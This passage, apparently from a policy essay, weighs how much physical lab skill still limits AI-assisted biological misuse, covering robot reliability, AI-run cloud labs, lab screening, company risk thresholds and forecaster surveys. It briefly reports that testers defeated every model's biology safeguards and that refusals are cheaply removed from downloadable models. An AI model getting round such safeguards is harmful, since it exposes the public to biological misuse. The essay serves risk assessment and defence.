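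Figure's speed and accuracy targets are hard to meet together. The company wanted each cycle to take 84 seconds, or about 430 cycles in a ten-hour shift. A robot that got exactly 99% of them right would still misplace parts about four times a shift, and someone would have to step in unless it could correct the mistakes itself. The published totals imply about 30,000 cycles at an average of 150 seconds each. Some of the extra time may have been spent on testing or waiting for the assembly line, so this does not show that the robots were slow. But Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) indicates that people in car plants were still faster in August 2026.

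Maxam (2026) reports in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* that the robots spent the shift sorting parts. Xiaomi's published figures show that they succeeded at 90.2% of their tasks in March and 98% by July, so failures fell from about one in ten to one in 50. The company trained the underlying model on 100,000 hours of data from real robots.

A 98% success rate is useful in a factory where someone can fix the occasional failure, but much less useful for a long job that nobody supervises. If a job needed 20 such tasks to all succeed, the chance of finishing it would be about 67%, compared with 13% at the March rate.

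Unfamiliar surroundings make robots much less reliable. In September 2026, Figure tested newer software in 30 homes that its robots had not seen before. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). A model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour did so in 9%.

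The household and factory figures come from different robots doing different jobs, so the gap between 56% and 98% does not measure the effect of surroundings alone. Still, a factory can keep its parts, racks and lighting the same every day. An improvised laboratory would probably be more like an unfamiliar home, and many materials are harder to handle because they do not hold their shape. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) explains that even when separating two pieces of fabric, a robot distorts them if it uses too much force and cannot grip them if it uses too little.

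Robots need maintenance, so using one in place of skilled hands may still require a skilled technician. At BMW, the forearm failed more often than any other part of Figure's robot, because it had to fit several moving joints into a tight, hot space. Figure has since begun retiring all its Figure 02 robots in favour of a redesigned successor. This looks more like normal product development than a failed product, but it also means a buyer could depend on the manufacturer for parts and updates.

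Makers of humanoid robots expect rapid growth. Executives at the Shanghai company Agibot predicted a move to large-scale commercial use in 2026, according to *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (China Daily, 2026). In *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (Koetsier, 2026), the president of Hexagon Robotics discussed what it would take to put 1,000 humanoids to work. Selling more robots for repetitive factory work would produce more data and lower prices, but it would not by itself show that the robots can do delicate work.

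### What AI decided and what people still did

Laboratories can avoid some of these problems by building the room around the machines. It is less clear how much of the work the AI and the machines then do. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) described a project with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 suggested changes to a routine, harmless molecular biology procedure. Scientists ran the experiments and gave the results to the model, which used them to suggest further changes. The best version was 79 times as efficient as the original.

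OpenAI says the gain is specific to its set-up. Many of the most promising changes also had smaller effects when the scientists repeated the tests, so the project depended on their careful checking as well as on GPT-5's ideas.

A robot then ran the standard procedure and an early version of GPT-5's modified one. The modified procedure gave a 2.13-fold improvement, close to the 2.39-fold improvement by hand, so the robot's results showed which procedure was better. But the robot's absolute yield was about ten times lower than people's with both procedures. OpenAI thinks one thing to improve is how well the robot reproduces the subtleties of manual handling.

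The next project used far more automation. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 looked for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. It used Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud laboratory in Boston, where robots carry out experiments that users specify remotely through software. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six months and cut the cost to 40% below the best earlier result. In Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026), Ginkgo's founders said they want human scientists to oversee robotic versions of themselves.

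Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that GPT-5 chose the mixtures, analysed the results and proposed the next round, while Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions that the robots followed, prepared the materials, and loaded and unloaded the machines. The staff also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested and improved some of the materials when the results varied too much.

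Only two of the 480 batches that the laboratory ran from GPT-5's designs had fundamental flaws. But software had already rejected designs that the robots could not carry out, and the researchers asked for twice as many designs as they needed because some would not pass. The low error rate therefore reflects the software's checks as well as GPT-5's ability.

It is also hard to say how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, when the model gained access to the internet, data analysis tools and a paper describing the previous best method. But staff had improved two of the main ingredients just before that round, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes. The 40% figure comes from tests in small tubes, which staff handled manually when they retested the best mixtures.

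Google's more recent project gave AI a larger role in running the experiments. 张 (2026) reported in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that an AI system designed molecules, planned tests on a liquid-handling robot, read the results and revised its designs. At one point it appeared to have found better molecules, but comparison with controls showed that they did not recognise their target. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google calls the system a research prototype.

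| Project | What the AI decided | What people still did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Red Queen Bio | Which changes to test | All the experiments behind the 79-fold gain |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Which mixtures to test and what to try next | Robot instructions, materials, loading and some manual tests |
| Google | Designs, test plans and revisions | Checking designs and plans, and supervising the robot |

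All three projects are evidence that AI can direct useful laboratory work. They are weaker evidence that a person without laboratory skills could do the same, because experienced staff had set up the equipment and were available to fix it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a September 2026 review, similarly finds that laboratory agents in general do not remove the engineering requirements of a laboratory.

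### Robots that finish an experiment that failed

Automation lets a laboratory make far more attempts. According to Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026), robots at the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials, work through the night at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the system alerts a graduate student, who logs in, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem.

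A laboratory robot can finish its instructions without reporting an error even though the experiment has failed, which is harder to notice than a jammed rack. *AEGIS* (2026) calls such robots "biologically blind" because they carry out commands with no awareness of what the experiment is for. The bad data can then mislead an AI system that uses them to choose the next experiment. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists other problems that can pass unnoticed, including contamination, mixed-up samples and gradual drift in the results.

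Running many attempts helps much less if nobody can tell which ones worked. The A-Lab's team reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target materials (71%), but the journal later corrected the paper after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. It was hard to establish what the robots had achieved, even with a skilled team and measuring instruments.

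AutoLabs is an AI system that turns requests into instructions for a laboratory robot. According to the trade publication R&D World, its final version loaded the instructions for four of five test experiments correctly every time, but the robot could physically complete only two of the five.

### Connecting the machines

Physical integration may be the barrier falling fastest. Laboratory instruments often cannot communicate with one another, so specialists spend weeks or months writing software to connect them. On August 27, 2026, Anthropic released an early version of its Model Hardware Standard, which Forlini (2026) describes as the company's first move into physical AI. The standard gives AI agents a common way to find instruments, read their measurements and operate them. Anthropic says this reduces the integration work to hours or minutes.

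Early users report large savings. A group at Carnegie Mellon University used an AI agent to coordinate instruments on three computers with incompatible interfaces, and ran one type of experiment about three times as fast. Anthropic selected these examples from its partners, so they are weak evidence of how often the standard fails. They are consistent with the results of Project Fetch, where Claude was best at connecting to the hardware.

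Even with better connections, someone still has to understand what is happening in the samples. Researchers at the drug company Genentech had to explain to Claude that some errors were physical problems, not software bugs. Someone without laboratory experience might have let it keep debugging the software.

Anthropic's standard does not yet work with instruments that lack a programming interface, though a robot arm can sometimes press their buttons instead. In *LabApprentice* (2026), an AI agent operates unmodified laboratory instruments and revises its code after testing it on a real bench. This could make it possible to automate older and cheaper equipment. The paper also describes an earlier system, ARCHITECT, that saves people's corrections for later use. Having those corrections reduced its requests for human help from 4.67 to 0.83 per trial. ARCHITECT did not use laboratory instruments,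 but the result suggests that the need for supervision can fall quickly once a robot retains what people teach it.

### From skill to permission

Customers of a remote laboratory do not need hands-on skill, but its operators still do, and the operators decide which customers to accept and what work to run. Automated facilities therefore shift much of the barrier from skill to access. This makes it more important to screen customers by checking who they are and whether they have a legitimate reason for the work.

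The risk that an automated laboratory adds depends heavily on how well it screens requests. Suppose, in a hypothetical case unrelated to any weapon, that a person has a 10% chance of completing a hands-on stage alone and an 80% chance with an automated laboratory that does no screening. If screening stops 95% of harmful requests, and people who are refused go back to trying by themselves, the average chance is 13.5%, so screening would remove nearly all of the added risk. If a refusal also led to an investigation, the chance might fall below 10%.

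Each novice has to learn hands-on work separately, but a facility's screening policy applies to all its customers at once. A stricter policy could therefore protect against many people immediately, and a careless one could help many of them. Technical limits can support the policy. In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 could choose only from a list of available ingredients and had to stay within limits set by people. Smith and colleagues set these limits to keep the experiments valid and feasible, but an operator could use similar controls for security.

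These limits do not restrain an actor that owns its laboratory, such as a state that can buy the machines, hire people to maintain them and approve its own projects. Automation is therefore likely to help well-resourced actors before it helps a lone novice, who would need a great deal of money or an operator's permission.

Access to the software that connects the machines may not stay restricted for long. Laboratories and manufacturers currently have to apply to use Anthropic's standard, but the company plans to make it open source. It says it is developing safeguards against physical misuse and will publish safety guidance with the release. Once anyone can use the standard, control over equipment, materials and the AI models will matter more.

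General-purpose robots would be harder to control, because their owners could use them without needing a laboratory to accept the work. A robot that fails at 44% of household tasks in a new home is a poor substitute for a trained technician. But Xiaomi cut its failure rate on a narrow job to a fifth in four months, so it is hard to predict from today's results how long this limitation will last. Success in unfamiliar rooms without supervision is a better warning sign than the number of humanoid robots in factories.

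## Whether risk assessments overstate or understate the physical barrier

Anyone who assesses the risk from an AI model has to assume how well its users could carry out its advice. Assessors overstate the physical barrier if they assume people would fail at hands-on work they could actually do, which makes the risk look too small. They understate the barrier if they assume a good written plan is most of the work, which makes the risk look too large.

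### Who the thresholds have in mind

AI companies set thresholds for how capable a model can be before it needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent doctoral graduates, could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

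OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. It requires safeguards before the company deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run equipment through the whole process without human intervention.

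OpenAI uses "novice" to mean someone with a basic relevant technical background. Fortune (2025) described the concern as people with "little to no scientific expertise", a less capable group. The difference matters because someone with a year of laboratory classes has already overcome some of the obstacles that stop a complete beginner.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets a threshold based on whether a model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm in a set of reference scenarios. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international panel of experts, sets no threshold. It notes that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices, and that the remaining strength of the material barriers is hard to assess.

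| Assessment | Actor it assumes | How it treats physical work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, lower threshold | People with basic technical training | Judged from written plans, expert conversations and computer tasks |
| Anthropic, higher threshold | A well-funded team with recent doctorates | Judged from similar tests and specialists' opinions |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with some relevant training | Judged mostly from written tests |
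| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or AI running equipment | Part of the definition in the second case |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Estimated as part of expected harm |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Mainly novices | Left open as hard to assess |

The companies define their thresholds by real-world outcomes, but they mostly test what people and models can write, so someone has to estimate what the written results imply about those outcomes.

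### From a graded plan to an estimate of risk

Anthropic explained in a February 2026 risk report how it makes that estimate for the lower threshold. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% and those with only the internet scored 25%, a ratio of 2.53, which was a little below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for this test. Every participant made critical errors. Anthropic still gave the model stronger safeguards.

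The company says such scores are hard to translate into risk because it does not know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and it has to test stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. It therefore treats physical execution as a source of uncertainty in the assessment and has no measured value for it.

Anthropic now applies the stronger safeguards to any model at least as capable as Opus 4 on automated tests. It keeps the more expensive human trials for weaker models when it is unclear whether they need those safeguards. This is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, but it means the models most likely to be dangerous get fewer of the trials that could show how dangerous they are.

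For new weapons, Anthropic has also estimated probabilities, which Zvi (2026) lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blogger's commentary on the company's August report. Anthropic put the chance that a given threat actor makes an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk per actor of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. Zvi reports overall estimates of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such actors would produce.

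The two ends of that range differ by a factor of 400, and the physical barrier is one of the main unknowns because it largely determines the chance that an attempt succeeds. Zvi objects that this chance should depend on how much the AI helps, and asks how many attempts each actor could make. If each of the ten actors who tried could make three independent attempts, each actor's chance of success would rise from 10% to 27%, and the highest estimate from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 18.

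Outsiders have also questioned whether these judgements rest on enough people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* agreed that Claude Mythos 5.1 had probably not crossed the higher threshold, but noted that some of the decisive exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. It also noted that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside check of its conclusion.

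### Why "cannot rule it out" is enough

Since October 2024, Anthropic has required an affirmative case that a model is far enough from a threshold. A model can therefore trigger safeguards without anyone showing that it is dangerous. This happened with Opus 4 in 2025, when the company was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to hacking when it announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a new model.

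Waiting for proof would be a poor policy in biology, because a complete test would mean building a weapon. The two possible mistakes also have very different costs. If p is the chance that the model really is over the threshold, H is the harm that safeguards would then prevent and C is what they cost, adding them makes sense when

p × H > C

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing $20 billion in harm. Safeguards that would prevent that harm are worth adding if they cost less than $2 billion. A company can therefore have good reason to add them even if it believes the physical barrier would stop most novices.

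This also means that the decision is weak evidence about the barrier. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its best-protected models "potentially do meet" the lower threshold and rated the risk "very low but not negligible". In August, according to Webull, the company said it was now acting as though its models had crossed that threshold, and it rated the risk as low. Nobody published a new laboratory trial with novices between the two statements. The models had become much better at planning and answering questions, but how much this improved anyone's laboratory work was as uncertain as before.

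A threshold for safeguards should probably lean towards understating the physical barrier, because missing a real threat is worse than raising a false alarm. An estimate of how likely an attack is should be unbiased. Much of the argument about exaggeration comes from people mistaking safeguard thresholds for estimates of likelihood.

### What 77 forecasters expected

The best evidence that experts underestimate the barrier comes from a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Before the results of Hong and colleagues' trial were known, it asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median forecasts:

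| Group | Internet only | AI and internet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters overestimated both how easy the work would be for novices without AI and how much AI would help. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate for success rates both with and without AI, but they implied the smallest relative gain from AI, from 30% to 40%, while the superforecasters expected the rate to double. The virologists seem mainly to have forgotten how hard their own work is for a beginner. The Russian weapons scientist who at first told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that terrorists could easily repeat his work had made the same mistake.

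There were only 17 virologists, so some of the gap between the groups could be due to chance. No comparison between the groups was statistically significant, though the superforecasters ranked lowest and the virologists highest in more than 75% of the simulated samples the researchers drew from the data.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. This includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results went from 0.18% to 0.10%.

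So the forecasters had expected about five times as many successes in the AI group as there were, but cut their estimate of the risk by only a third. One reason may be that they did not think novices' laboratory skill was the main thing holding outbreaks back. Their answers to hypothetical questions suggest this too:

| Supposed success rate with AI in a 2026 repeat | Median risk of an outbreak in 2028 |
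| --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25%, against 5% without AI | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

These points lie close to a straight line, which gives a risk of about 0.2% when extended to a success rate of zero. The forecasters answered roughly as if two-thirds of the risk at the lowest success rate would remain if no novice ever succeeded. Accidents, trained attackers and states could account for the remaining risk. A fivefold uplift for novices would therefore only about double the total risk.

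These risk figures are rough, however. The forecasters' original median estimates were that 27% of the AI group would succeed and that the risk was 0.3%. For the hypothetical case, with a similar success rate of 25%, their median risk estimate was 0.7%. Medians of answers to different questions need not be consistent, but the mismatch suggests that the forecasters were unsure how laboratory skill translates into outbreaks.

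The survey is good evidence that experts overstated what the AI models of mid-2025 could do for a novice in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that they overstate the risk in general. They were wrong about one trial with one generation of models, and the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate. Parry and colleagues point out that AI has tended to improve faster on computer benchmarks than forecasters expected. The same experts could easily underestimate both how hard bench work is and how quickly the models will improve.

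The forecasters may even have overcorrected. After seeing the results, the median forecaster expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%. The forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the result, so their agreement doesn't show that they know much about newer models.

### Mistakes that make the barrier look too low

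Risk assessments most commonly understate the physical barrier by treating a benchmark score as a measure of physical ability. In mid-2024, the UK AI Security Institute first found a model that beat experts at answering laboratory troubleshooting questions. By late 2025, every leading model it tested did so, and the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts, who got 44% of the marks. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts on questions that included photographs of the kind a novice might take.

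But leading models from about the same time did not clearly increase the number of novices who finished Hong and colleagues' trial, where people had to notice and describe the problems themselves. The Institute cautions that its tests do not capture every factor that affects real-world impact.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. This result indicates the direction of the change but not its size, because an expert who thinks AI has raised the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.2% would give the same answer as one who thinks it has raised it from 1% to 10%.

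### Mistakes that make it look too high

The 2025 trial tested one year's models, and newer models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Concluding from that trial alone that novices cannot do this work and that AI does not help would treat the older models' failure as permanent. It would also give the false reassurance that Brent and McKelvey warn about.

Testing only novices misses another part of the risk. A company could run an excellent trial of novices and still learn almost nothing about how much a model helps working scientists, like those in the five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed.

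Assessments can also ignore repeated attempts. If 5% of people succeeded in eight weeks, and the rest kept trying with the same chance in each further eight-week period, about 28% would succeed within a year. The true figure could be lower, because such attempts are not independent, or higher, because people learn. A trial that ends after eight weeks cannot show which effect is larger.

Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need an AI model's help over weeks or months, so it concentrates its safeguards on preventing sustained misuse. It says it is less confident in them if a single session could be enough. Zvi thinks one session could be enough for a person who lacks only one piece of knowledge. A trained scientist is more likely to be in that position than a novice, who usually lacks several.

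### What each mistake costs

If governments believed that the yearly risk of a large outbreak was 0.3% when AI had raised it to 0.7%, they would underestimate the expected losses. Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 had reduced the world's economic output by $13.8 trillion by 2024. For an outbreak of that size, the underestimate would be about $55 billion a year, not counting deaths. For one that did $1 trillion of damage, it would be $4 billion a year.

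Understating the physical barrier does less harm at any one time, but the harm recurs every day. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Most people who ask an AI model about biology are students, doctors and researchers, and some of the work they lose could have prevented disease. In its February report, Anthropic had doubted whether blocking everything relevant to new weapons would do society more good than harm. Exemptions for trusted users reduce the harm. One large life sciences company was already allowed up to 10,000 of them, but small laboratories and independent researchers are likely to find them harder to get.

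A company can loosen a filter quickly once it learns that the filter was unnecessary, but whether it can strengthen one that is too weak in time depends on how much warning it gets. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, argues that the stakes are relatively low for models that a company runs itself, because small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse and the company could then withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for cyberattacks, which are frequent, but less convincing for biology. Attempts there are rare and Anthropic expects little early warning, so the first sign that the barrier had weakened might be a serious attack.

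Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can restore the safeguards they remove from their copies. The UK AI Security Institute reports that users can cheaply remove the trained refusals from freely downloadable models, and that in late 2025 these models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Anyone who releases one is therefore relying on the physical barriers to hold for as long as people keep copies. Overstating those barriers is most dangerous for these models, so the case for testing trained people as well as novices before release is also strongest for them.

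Limiting harm from closed models also depends to some extent on physical barriers, because the models' safeguards delay misuse but don't reliably prevent it. The Institute defeated the safeguards against biological misuse in every system it tested, although the expert time it needed rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

Some measures are worth having whether risk assessments overstate or understate the physical barrier. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* argues that AI should strengthen societies' preparedness faster than it increases the risk, and Anthropic (2026) has proposed public investment to make biological attacks harder to carry out. Better disease surveillance would help against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents even if AI added nothing to the danger. Checks on who can buy materials or use an automated laboratory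 are most useful if access is a barrier, so people who think physical barriers protect us have the most reason to fund those checks.
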